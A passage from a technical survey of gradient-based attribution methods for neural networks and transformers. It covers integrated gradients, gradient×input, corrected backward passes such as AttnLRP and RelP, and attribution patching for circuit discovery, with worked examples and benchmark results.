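| IG, rising part only | 0.535 | 0.148 |
| Guided IG | 0.547 | 0.155 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.592 | 0.108 |

Their method also came first on the other two networks and on two more insertion measures. It needs about a third more compute than 50-step IG, because it first runs the model at 50 points to find where the logit rises and then concentrates its gradient computations there.

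Walker and colleagues say that the method keeps completeness as long as the output never falls along the line, but this appears to be wrong. In the example of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the output never falls and rises by 1, but their formula gives a score of 2 because the extra factor is 2 on the half of the line where the output rises. The scores may still rank pixels well, which is all that insertion and deletion measure, but they no longer add up to the change in output, so the completeness gap can't be used to check the number of steps.

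### Questions that complete scores cannot answer

Gradient×input's score of 0 in that example is wrong as a measure of how much $x$ contributed, but it correctly indicates that a slightly larger $x$ would not change the output. IG's score of 1 might suggest that it would. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a general weakness of complete methods.

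The idea already works with one feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and compare two models:

- Model A outputs $x/2$ everywhere.
- Model B outputs $2x$ up to $x = 1$ and $3 - x$ after that.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 in both. But increasing $x$ from 2 raises model A's output and lowers model B's, so you can't tell from the score which model you have.

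The theorem extends this to models with many features. It says that a user who sees only the score can do no better than random guessing at telling two kinds of behaviour near the input apart. More precisely, the guaranteed rate of correct detections can't exceed the worst-case rate of false alarms. It holds under these conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. IG and SHAP both qualify.
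- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all those models, so it doesn't prove that IG fails on a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They tested whether each method could tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and 20-step IG did about as well as guessing in nearly every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes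 did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. An all-zero baseline was generally worse for IG than one with every feature at its minimum, but there was no way to know that in advance.

The theorem doesn't cover gradient×input, which is linear in this sense but not complete. In the example, gradient×input gives model A a score of 1 and model B a score of −2, so the sign is right both times. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can reliably detect whether a small enough change to a feature affects the output. Gradient×input can too, unless the input value is zero, because dividing the score by that value recovers the gradient. In ReLU networks without biases, gradient×input is complete, but the theorem still doesn't apply because those networks can't represent model B, so the third condition fails.

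This is less of an advantage for text than it might seem. Adding up the products for a token discards the separate gradients, and the sum shows only whether stretching the token's embedding slightly would raise the output. People usually want to know what would happen without the word, which is a change far outside any small neighbourhood. The theorem doesn't cover that change, and gradient×input has no guarantee for it either.

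Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it by running the model. A test with a guaranteed detection rate can take many runs. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small local effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. Checking one specific suspicion takes far fewer. For example, one forward pass with *Dana* deleted is enough to test whether the classifier's output for one review depends on the signature.

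## Correcting the backward pass in transformers

Transformers can produce misleading gradient×input scores even when the output hasn't levelled off. The cause is normalization layers, which divide each token's vector by a measure of its size. Doubling the vector doubles the divisor too, so the result stays the same. In symbols, $f(kx) = f(x)$ for every positive $k$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives

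$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

The left side is the sum of the gradient×input scores. It is zero however much the vector matters.

The vector $x = (3, 4)$ has length $\lVert x\rVert = 5$, so the function $f(x) = x_1/\lVert x\rVert$ outputs 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so the gradient×input scores are 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0. If the backward pass treats $\lVert x\rVert$ as the constant 5, the gradient becomes (0.2, 0) and the scores become 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

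Extra integration steps don't help here. Real normalization layers add a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so the output starts at 0 for a zero vector. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the output completes 90% of its rise in the first 0.04% of the line from zero to the input. IG with 50 midpoints misses that rise and gives scores of 2.26 and −2.26. The exact integral gives 3.75 and −3.15, which add up to the output of 0.6, as completeness requires, but each score is several times larger in magnitude than that output.

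### Before or after the first normalization

The comparison of aggregation rules showed that, in BERT, the signed sums of the full embeddings are practically zero before the first normalization layer. After that layer, they need not be zero. The L2 norm doesn't reveal this difference because it is positive even for scores like 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero.

Moving the measuring point is not enough for Llama models, because they also carry an unnormalized copy of each embedding forward. Doubling the embedding of *superb* doubles this copy but doesn't change what the first attention block computes from the word. The signed sum at the embedding therefore measures only the effect of scaling the copy and omits the word's effect through the first attention block. Later normalization layers cause the same problem in both kinds of model, which is a reason to correct the backward pass itself.

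Unless a study's code shows where it took the gradient, a poor result for gradient×input can't be put down to the zero-sum rule.

### Holding attention constant

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced the problem layer by layer. They rewrote gradient×input as a form of layer-wise relevance propagation and checked each layer for conservation, meaning that the total score stays the same from one layer to the next. If every layer passes, the input scores add up to the output.

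For a normalization layer, they proved that the total below the layer equals the total above it times

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

If the variance is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the total gets through.

Attention also breaks conservation, though in a less regular way. An attention head outputs a weighted average of token vectors, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}x_i$, and computes the weights $p_{ij}$ from the tokens too. A token therefore affects the output through both its vector and the weights, and the gradient includes both effects. Under simplifying assumptions, Ali and colleagues showed that the total attribution changes by a term that depends on the covariance between the tokens and their matching scores, which the softmax turns into weights. The explanation can therefore overstate the contribution of some heads and understate that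 of others.

Their remedy is to treat both the attention weights $p_{ij}$ and the divisor in each normalization layer as constants in the backward pass. Attention and normalization are then linear, so ordinary gradient×input conserves the total attribution through them.

To see what holding attention constant changes, suppose two tokens have the one-number embeddings 1 and −1, and the head computes its weights by applying the softmax to those numbers. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.76.

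| | First token | Second token | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 1.09 | 0.09 | 1.18 |
| Gradient×input, weights constant | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0.76 |
| Actual fall in output when set to zero | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.76 |

With constant weights, the total is exactly right. But ordinary gradient×input comes closer to the effect of removing either token alone, and it gets the sign right for the second token. So conservation is a reason to trust the total rather than the individual scores.

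Ali and colleagues tested the rules on seven text datasets and two graph datasets. For text, they started with a sentence of placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. A larger area is better. The table gives four of the results.

| Scores | IMDB reviews | SST-2 review sentences | Emotion in tweets | Hate in tweets |
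|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .673 | .664 | .516 | .640 |
| Gradient×input | .920 | .847 | .652 | .772 |
| Attention constant | .911 | .855 | .675 | .797 |
| Normalization constant | .935 | .907 | .735 | .829 |
| Both constant | .939 | .908 | .750 | .838 |

Using both rules gave the best result on all nine datasets, and also in a second test that removed the lowest-scored tokens first. Most of the gain came from the normalization rule. On SST-2, that rule alone raised the area by .060, and adding the attention rule raised it by another .001. The attention rule by itself made the result slightly worse on IMDB.

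Ali and colleagues didn't test IG, and their gradient×input baseline uses the signed sum, so the gain over the L2 norm is unknown. In their tests, plain gradient×input beat generic attention attribution on six of the nine datasets, whereas Liu and colleagues found the opposite order on their two image-question transformers.

### AttnLRP and RelP, rule by rule

Two later methods correct more of the network. AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) scores input tokens and internal units. RelP, short for relevance patching (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), scores internal components by comparing two inputs. It multiplies a corrected gradient by the difference between a component's activations on the two inputs, whereas gradient×input multiplies the gradient by the activation itself.

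The table shows what each method does in the backward pass. The RelP column gives the rules Jafari and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Part of the network | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient, with a small stabilizer | Ordinary gradient |
| Activation function | Ordinary gradient | Output divided by input | Output divided by input |
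| Normalization | Divisor constant | Divisor constant | Divisor constant |
| Softmax in attention | No score passes through | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |
| Attention weights times values | Whole score to the values | Half to each | Ordinary gradient |
| Gate in a feed-forward layer | Ordinary gradient | Half to each | Half to each |

**Linear layers.** Each input gets a share of the score proportional to its weight times its value. This matches gradient×input, and any bias keeps its own share. For image transformers, AttnLRP uses the γ-rule, a variant that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's output. This reduces the noise from opposing contributions.

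**Activation functions** have one input and one output, so the whole score passes from the output to the input. In gradient terms, the rule replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, as relevance propagation does in Ancona and colleagues' account. This matters for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use. At an input of −1, GELU outputs −0.16, but its slope is −0.08, so gradient×input gives +0.08, which has the wrong sign. Multiplying the ratio by the input gives −0.16. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method left this rule out.

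**Softmax.** AttnLRP uses the ordinary gradient here and accepts that it doesn't conserve the total. If $s_i$ is the softmax output for input $x_i$ and $R_i$ is the score that arrives there, the score passed down is

$$x_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

Achtibat and colleagues justify the loss by pointing out that a softmax over $N$ inputs outputs $1/N$ even when all its inputs are zero. That part of the output acts as a bias and can't be attributed to any input. Forcing conservation can assign a score to an input whose value is zero, and the next layer down then divides by a number close to zero. In their example, a passage about Mount Everest, two earlier rules of this kind produced scores as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

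**Products.** The half rule corrects the double counting in the earlier example of $x_1x_2$. With inputs 2 and 3, it gives each factor a score of 3 instead of 6. AttnLRP applies it to the product of attention weights and values, and to the product of queries and keys, from which the head computes those weights. RelP needs it for the gated feed-forward layers in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, but not for GPT-2 or Pythia, which have no such gates.

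AttnLRP therefore differs most from Ali and colleagues' method in the credit it gives a word that only directs attention. When a prompt contains a passage and a question, the words of the question may determine which part of the passage the model attends to. Ali and colleagues' method treats the attention weights as constant, so those words get no credit for this. AttnLRP passes part of the score back to them through the queries and keys.

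### Why the cost stays low

A program can apply most of these rules by marking parts of the calculation as constant. In the pseudocode below, `const` returns its argument unchanged in the forward pass and blocks the gradient in the backward pass. In PyTorch, this operation is `detach()`.

```
norm:        y = (x - mean(x)) / const(std(x))
activation:  y = x * const(act(x) / x)
product:     y = 0.5 * a * b + 0.5 * const(a * b)
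```

Every line gives the same value as the original operation. After these changes, the program runs ordinary gradient×input, with one forward and one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes AttnLRP in a similar way, as the input times a modified gradient. Code that writes out every propagation rule separately runs more slowly, and the documentation of LXT, which implements AttnLRP, describes its explicit version as slow.

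Blocking gradients can save time, because the program doesn't compute gradients through the terms treated as constants. On SST-2, Ali and colleagues measured 0.017 seconds per explanation for gradient×input and 0.012 seconds with both of their rules. If AttnLRP recomputes activations to save memory, its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. RelP needs two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass.

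### Results on input tokens

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with plain gradient×input and with 20-step IG on large language models. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they replaced tokens from the highest score to the lowest, repeated this in reverse order, and measured the area between the two output curves. The tasks were classifying film reviews and predicting the next word in Wikipedia text.

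They also used SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset with marked answers. For this dataset, the table shows how often the top-scored token fell inside the marked answer, counting only correctly answered questions. This measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Higher is better in every column.

| Scores | Reviews, Llama 2 | Wikipedia, Llama 2 | SQuAD, Mixtral 8x7B | SQuAD, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
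| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | .03 | .03 |
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | 0.18 | .56 | .60 |
| IG, 20 steps | 1.23 | 4.05 | .68 | .10 |
| Generic attention attribution | 1.61 | 9.79 | .91 | .94 |
| Ali and colleagues' method | 1.72 | 7.85 | .50 | .91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | .96 | .94 |

These are the worst results so far for the idea that gradient×input is a good compromise. On Llama 2, its faithfulness is barely above random, with reported errors of 0.05 on the reviews and 0.13 on Wikipedia. IG does much better, but it reaches only 49% and 37% of AttnLRP's scores and needs about 20 times as much compute. Gradient×input's scores aren't meaningless, since it still gives the top score to an answer token in more than half of the SQuAD questions. But those results come from different models and don't show that it is faithful to Llama 2.

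Achtibat and colleagues were testing their own method, and they tuned the settings of several competitors on part of the data but ran IG with its software's default number of steps. IG's score fell from .68 on Mixtral to .10 on Flan-T5, which is a reason not to treat any single IG score as typical. But tuning can't explain the gap between AttnLRP and plain gradient×input, because gradient×input has no steps or noise level to set.

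In image transformers, by contrast, the γ-rule matters more than passing scores through the softmax. On ViT-B/16, gradient×input scored 0.80, IG 1.54 and Ali and colleagues' method 2.53. Adding the γ-rule to Ali and colleagues' method raised its score to 6.06. AttnLRP with the γ-rule, which also passes scores through the softmax, reached 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues recommend holding attention constant on such models when speed matters. *Playing the Network Backward* reports a localization score of 0.711 on the same architecture with attention held constant, and 0.624 with the full gradient through the attention block.

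No such comparison on input tokens exists for RelP. Jafari and colleagues tested it on internal components, where it usually tracked measured effects better than ordinary gradients did. RelP's rules for attention differ from AttnLRP's, so AttnLRP's results on Llama 2 don't carry over to RelP.

### Scores that are no longer the model's gradient

The obvious objection to a corrected backward pass is that it doesn't compute the network's gradient. Its result depends on the chosen rules as well as on the network's function. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes RelP's gradient as belonging to a "replacement model" with the same forward values and different derivatives.

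Conservation doesn't determine the choice of rules. The function $x_1/\lVert x\rVert$ is also a product, $x_1$ times $1/\lVert x\rVert$. One could apply the half rule to that product and divide the second half in proportion to $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. At (3, 4), the possibilities are:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Norm constant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
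| Half rule | 0.408 | 0.192 | 0.6 |
| Actual fall when set to zero | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

Both corrected versions conserve the total, but they give $x_2$ different scores, and neither shows that removing it would raise the output. Gradient×input does show this, and its score of −0.384 is close to the true value, but its total for the whole vector is wrong. For text, people usually want that total, because a token's score is the sum over its embedding.

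*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) notes that the corrected rules change only the backward pass, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) says the same of RelP. The model therefore still makes the same prediction, and the scores explain that prediction rather than a different one. This doesn't show that they divide the credit correctly.

Ali and colleagues give a stronger reply, arguing that the gradient describes a transformer only locally and so was never a reliable measure of what each input contributed. Achtibat and colleagues add a derivation of the constant-norm rule from a Taylor expansion of the normalization layer around zero. Expanding around the actual input leaves nearly the whole output in a constant term that belongs to no input, and the expansion around zero has no such term. They then rely on tests that replace tokens and measure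 the output, in which the corrected scores do better.

That evidence is convincing for ranking tokens in the models tested, but the ordinary gradient is still the right tool for predicting the effect of small changes. *Playing the Network Backward* points out that, because attention is held constant, the scores explain the network only for the attention pattern it actually produced. They therefore can't show how a different word would have changed that pattern.

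The rules also have to suit the architecture, which Jafari and colleagues list as a limitation. AttnLRP's γ-rule has a parameter that needs tuning for each model and dataset. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) group AttnLRP and RelP as manual modifications of gradient×input, and warn that gradient-based methods in general can miss computations that cause the output.

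## Scoring a model's internal components

The classifier that relies on the signature *Dana* passes that information from the embedding to the output through some of its attention heads and feed-forward blocks. To find out which ones, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two inputs that differ only in the feature being studied, such as the original review and a copy signed *Erin*. They then rerun the model on the original, replace one component's activation with its value from the copy, and record how the target score changes. If the positive logit falls from 2.4 to 1.1 when one head gets its *Erin* value, that head carries much of the signature's influence.

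Every component needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in a 2023 post, estimates all the effects at once. If a component has the activation $a$ on the original input and $a'$ on the contrasting one, then

$$f(\text{with } a \text{ replaced by } a') - f(\text{original}) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

This is gradient×input with the contrasting activation as the baseline. The sign is reversed because the formula estimates how much the swap changes the output. Suppose the head outputs (1.0, 2.0) on the original review and (0.2, 1.5) on the copy, and the gradient with respect to the head's output is (1.5, 0.4). The estimate is −1.2 − 0.2 = −1.4, close to the measured −1.3.

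One backward pass is enough for the whole network because it computes the gradient at every activation. The language model GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which are connections from the output of one head or block to the input of another. Patching them one at a time takes 32,491 forward passes for a single pair of inputs, plus one for each unpatched input. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, that is equivalent to four forward passes, or about 8,000 times less compute.

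### Where the estimate fails

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with the effects they approximate. On a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the fit was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531. They concluded from the slope that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But scatter alone pulls a least-squares slope below 1. If they used ordinary least squares, the ratio of the two standard deviations is $0.531/\sqrt{0.27}$, or 1.02, so the estimates were about as large as the true effects overall but inaccurate for individual edges.

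For the worst outliers, they moved the activation gradually from one value to the other and found that the effect flattened out along the way, so the initial slope overestimated the total effect.

The method also fails completely for some target scores. Researchers often use the KL divergence to measure how far patching moves the output probabilities from the original ones. Like the distance that *Jacobian Scopes* ruled out as a target, the KL divergence has zero gradient at the original input, so every component scores zero.

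A second group studied components that matter but get scores near zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two causes and proposed a remedy for each:

- When a head attends almost entirely to one token, its softmax is saturated. With attention scores of 6 and 0, the first token gets 99.8% of the weight. If the contrasting input lowers the 6 to −6, the slope predicts a fall of 3 percentage points, while the weight really drops to 0.2%. The remedy is to recompute the softmax with the new values and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.
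- A component can raise the target score along one path and lower it along another. If the two effects nearly cancel in the gradient, a small error in either can hide the component. Applying dropout in the backward pass removes some paths at random and breaks the cancellation.

Missed components matter because researchers often use attribution patching as a filter. In the largest models, exhaustive patching can take millions to billions of forward passes, so Kramár and colleagues recommend patching only the components that the estimate ranks highly. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to get a statistical bound on how large any missed effect could be. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for curvature as well as slope.

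### Averaging the gradient inside the model

Syed and colleagues judged their scores by whether the top-scoring edges matched circuits that people had found by hand. A circuit is a small part of the network that is supposed to do a particular task by itself. On two of three tasks, attribution patching matched these circuits better than an established search method that patches edges one at a time.

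Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, argued that matching a known circuit is the wrong test. They kept the edges in a circuit, replaced the activations on all other edges with values from the contrasting input, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Faithfulness is 1 if all of it remains and 0 if the circuit does no better than the model does on the contrasting input. For example, GPT-2 small prefers the right country to the contrasting one by 6.12 logits on average, and by −6.72 on contrasting prompts. A circuit with a margin of 4.2 logits recovers 10.9 of this 12.8-logit difference, so its faithfulness is 0.85.

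The smallest attribution-patching circuit that included 90% of the components of a well-known circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of zero. On a second task, the faithfulness was 51%.

They compared edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses one gradient per pair of inputs, with a version called EAP-IG, which blends the embeddings of the two inputs in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. EAP-IG then multiplies the average by the same difference in activations as EAP. They used both methods to score all the edges of GPT-2 small on six tasks, then used a search to build circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful.

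| Task | Prompt and expected continuation | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave … to* (*Mary*) | Both level off at 0.6, while activation patching soon exceeds 0.8 |
| Gender bias | *The nurse said that* (*she*) | Both exceed 0.8 |
| Greater than | *The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17* (42 to 99) | EAP-IG ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits |
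| Capital and country | *Tirana, the capital of* (*Albania*) | EAP-IG ahead by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | *The keys on the cabinet* (*are*) | EAP completely unfaithful until 1,000 edges |
| Category names | *diamonds, and other* (*gems*) | At 2,000 edges, EAP about halfway, EAP-IG with KL divergence fully faithful |

EAP-IG was at least as faithful as EAP on every task. On subject–verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward block too low. Many of the heads EAP selected had no incoming edges, so the program removed them, which left the circuit empty at 100 and 200 edges.

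Hanna and colleagues found little evidence that EAP-IG produces better circuits because averaged gradients estimate the effects of patching more accurately. Its errors were about as large as EAP's. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with the patching effects (above 0.8 on every task), but its ranking of all the edges was further from the true ranking than EAP's. It agreed better only on roughly the top 50 edges, which was enough to produce better circuits because most edges hardly matter.

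### How many steps were enough

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG with 1 to 50 steps on three of the tasks (indirect object, greater-than and gender bias). With one step, EAP-IG is the same as EAP. Two steps gave unfaithful circuits on the greater-than task, but all the settings above two gave similar, high faithfulness, so three steps would have sufficed. They chose five to leave a margin, which takes five times as much compute as EAP.

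This is far below the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary, and Hanna and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the integral may not need to be accurate, since EAP-IG finds good circuits without estimating the patching effects accurately. Second, IG usually starts from a zero baseline such as a black image, while they use two ordinary sentences that differ by a word or so. The activations for the two sentences are probably close together, so the gradient can change less between them.

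The test has a gap, though. EAP-IG improved most on the other three tasks, and there they compared only two and five steps.

A simpler variant that averages two gradients, one at each input, did nearly as well. EAP-IG with five steps beat it only on subject–verb agreement. EAP already runs a forward pass on the contrasting input, so this variant adds only one backward pass. In the units used earlier, EAP takes 4, the two-gradient variant 6 and five-step EAP-IG 16.

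### Whole components on newer models

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods on several language models under the same rules. They reported that attribution methods and learned masks found circuits best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition on the benchmark, it helped to combine several methods and to filter out components whose contributions were unstable.

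In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues retuned gradient×input and IG on the benchmark instead of copying the published results. They used 12 combinations of task and model, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. In the first comparison, they scored whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

The benchmark's main score is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the components. A random ranking scores about 0.25. The second measure, compactness, is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the original answer above the contrasting one, averaged across circuit sizes with heavy weight on small circuits.

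| Method | Backward passes per task | Faithfulness area | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| IG, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| IG, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected Gradients | 100–1,000 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Activation patching | None, but 63,000–144,000 forward passes | 1.15 | 0.41 |
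| Learned mask | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Five steps were too few for five of the 12 combinations, where IG scored between 0.25 and 0.48 with five steps and between 1.02 and 1.52 with ten. None of those five involved GPT-2 small, the only model on which Hanna and colleagues had tested step counts. Going from ten steps to 30 did not improve the scores further. For edges, which Hanna and colleagues scored, five steps did nearly as well as ten (1.56 and 1.61).

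Expected Gradients has the most striking result in the table for anyone choosing gradient×input to save compute. This version takes one gradient per pair of inputs, as gradient×input does, but at a random point on the line between them. That change alone raised the area from 0.46 to 1.31, as good as ten-step IG, with no extra backward passes. AttnLRP did as well by correcting the backward pass. RelP reached only 0.72 in a version that holds attention constant, and 0.85 when Arora and colleagues let the gradient through attention.

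Activation patching performed worse than several methods that are supposed to approximate it. It measures each component's effect with all the others intact, but isolating a circuit removes most components at once, so choosing components by their exact individual effects doesn't necessarily give the best circuit.

The figure for gradient×input needs some caution. Arora and colleagues describe attribution patching as the same method under a new name, but they report its results separately. Attribution patching averages 0.87 on the ten combinations it covers, while gradient×input averages 0.49 on the same ten. Implementation details must account for some of the gap. Kramár and colleagues' corrected version of attribution patching has results for eight combinations, and both versions average 0.87 on those.

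The gap between gradient×input and IG also depends on the task, so agreement on one task doesn't guarantee agreement on another, even for the same model. In further tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods scored within 0.04 of each other on four sets of subject–verb agreement sentences. On four arithmetic tasks, gradient×input scored 0.14 each time, slightly worse than random, while IG scored between 0.91 and 1.20.

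### Single neurons

Arora and colleagues used the same eight tasks to compare methods on single neurons in the feed-forward blocks, scoring each neuron separately at each token. They limited every method in the table below to 5,000 backward passes, so IG used ten steps on each of 500 examples, while gradient×input could use up to 5,000 examples.

| Method | Faithfulness area | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
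| Gradient×input | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Expected Gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Learned mask | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Learned mask, trained more on small circuits | 3.90 | 0.62 |

With equal compute, gradient×input matches IG on the area but scores lower on compactness. About three quarters of the compactness difference comes from arithmetic, where gradient×input averages 0.34 and IG averages 0.52. On subject–verb agreement, they average 0.62 and 0.68.

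Gradient×input fails much less badly on single neurons than it did on whole components. When Arora and colleagues compared rankings of whole components, those from the weaker gradient methods differed from the learned mask's on feed-forward blocks but hardly on attention heads. Replacing a whole block is a large change, so a straight-line estimate is more likely to be wrong for a block than for one neuron.

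### What the learned mask does better

Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking by training a score for each component, starting from zero. At each step, the program draws a random number $k$ and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. A component with a weight of 0.8 keeps 80% of its own activation and takes the other 20% from the contrasting input. The program runs the model with these mixed activations and adjusts the scores so that the original answer keeps as large a lead as possible. Because $k$ varies, a single ranking has to work for circuits of every size.

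The method is closely related to IG. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to IG scores minus their average, with a path weight of $6t(1-t)$. The variable $t$ runs from 0 at the contrasting input to 1 at the original, so gradients near the midpoint count most. With learning switched off, the method scored 1.33, about the same as IG. The rise to 2.06 therefore comes from the later steps, which measure gradients in a model where the low-ranked components are already mostly replaced.

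On the benchmark's public test set, the mask had a larger area than gradient×input and IG on all 12 combinations. The final run for whole components took 500 backward passes, fewer than ten-step IG. For edges, the mask took 5,000 passes and scored 6.59, while five-step IG took 500 to 5,000 and scored 1.56. These counts exclude tuning. The learning rate needed adjusting, and for neurons the mask worked well only after another of the optimizer's default settings was changed. Older kinds of mask need separate training for each circuit size, and a full sweep of sizes took about 50 times as much compute and still did worse.

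The area exaggerates the mask's advantage. The mask trains on the logit difference, which the benchmark also measures. That difference has no upper limit, so a circuit can score far above 1 by leaving out components that lower it. By Hanna and colleagues' standard, where values near 1 are best, a circuit with six times the model's margin is a poor copy of the model. Arora and colleagues introduced compactness partly for this reason. On that measure, the gap nearly disappears for whole components, where ten-step IG gets 0.47 and the mask 0.48. On edges, five-step IG is ahead, with 0.93 compared with 0.83. Gradient×input trails on both measures for whole components, so the evidence against it there is firmer than the evidence for the mask over IG.

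### What carries over to input tokens

Expected Gradients can use just one random point per pair of inputs because Arora and colleagues' rankings combine the scores from at least 100 pairs, so errors at different points cancel out. An explanation of a single review doesn't have this averaging. In the earlier example of $\tanh(x)$ at an input of 3, the right score is 0.995, but a gradient at one random point between 0 and 3 can give any score from 0.03 to 3.

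The small step counts don't transfer to token scores either, because token scores need a different baseline. If the baseline is the copy signed *Erin*, every word the two reviews share scores zero. That leaves only the signature, and two forward passes measure its effect exactly. Inside the model, the same contrast is informative because changing the name alters activations in many components. Scoring every word of the review requires a baseline that differs from it at every word, such as all zeros. That baseline is much further from the review, so the gradient can change more along the line between them.

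The results show that the gradient at the original input can be a poor guide in current language models, and that the gradient at another point on the line can be much better for the same compute. The midpoint gradient is worth trying for tokens too, alongside ordinary gradient×input. It came much closer to the right score in the tanh example, but it may not help on real text, because the midpoint between a review and a zero baseline is a much stranger input than a blend of two sentences.

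Estimation is also less necessary for tokens, because masking each token of a prompt in turn takes hundreds of forward passes rather than tens of thousands.

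## Testing the scores on your own model

Results from other people's models are a weak guide to a new one. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran several methods on a BERT sentiment classifier and a film-review sentence containing the name *eastwood*. The L2 norm of the plain gradient gave *eastwood* the highest score in the sentence, gradient×input and LIME gave it the lowest, and IG put it in between. These scores couldn't settle whether the classifier relied on names. Tests on the model itself can help answer that question, and most take little compute.

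### Random scores and the plain gradient

The first comparison takes almost no extra compute, because the plain gradient comes from the same backward pass as gradient×input and random scores need no pass. The comparison should use the same measure for all three, with several random rankings per input to show how much their results vary.

If gradient×input falls within the range of the random rankings, you have no evidence that its scores are meaningful on this model. If it beats the random rankings but not the plain gradient, multiplying by the input doesn't improve the ranking. The signs of the scores then need separate evidence, because they come from the multiplication.

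Both failures occur on current kinds of language model. Huang and Chan measured faithfulness on the Llama and Mistral models that they timed, using soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Averaged over five datasets, gradient×input stayed within 0.004 of the plain gradient on both measures and both models. It also stayed within 0.014 of 16-step IG, so the extra steps barely changed average faithfulness. On SST-2's short review sentences, random scores beat both gradient×input and IG on comprehensiveness for both models.

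### A planted answer

You can test the attribution method on a case where you know the correct answer by adding a token that decides the label, retraining the model, and checking whether the method ranks that token first.

Bastings and colleagues tried this on three datasets: SST-2, the roughly ten times longer IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented tokens that didn't occur in the data, inserted them at random positions in copies of real examples, and set each label by one of three rules:

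- **Single token.** One token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens decide the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens appear, and whichever comes first decides the label.

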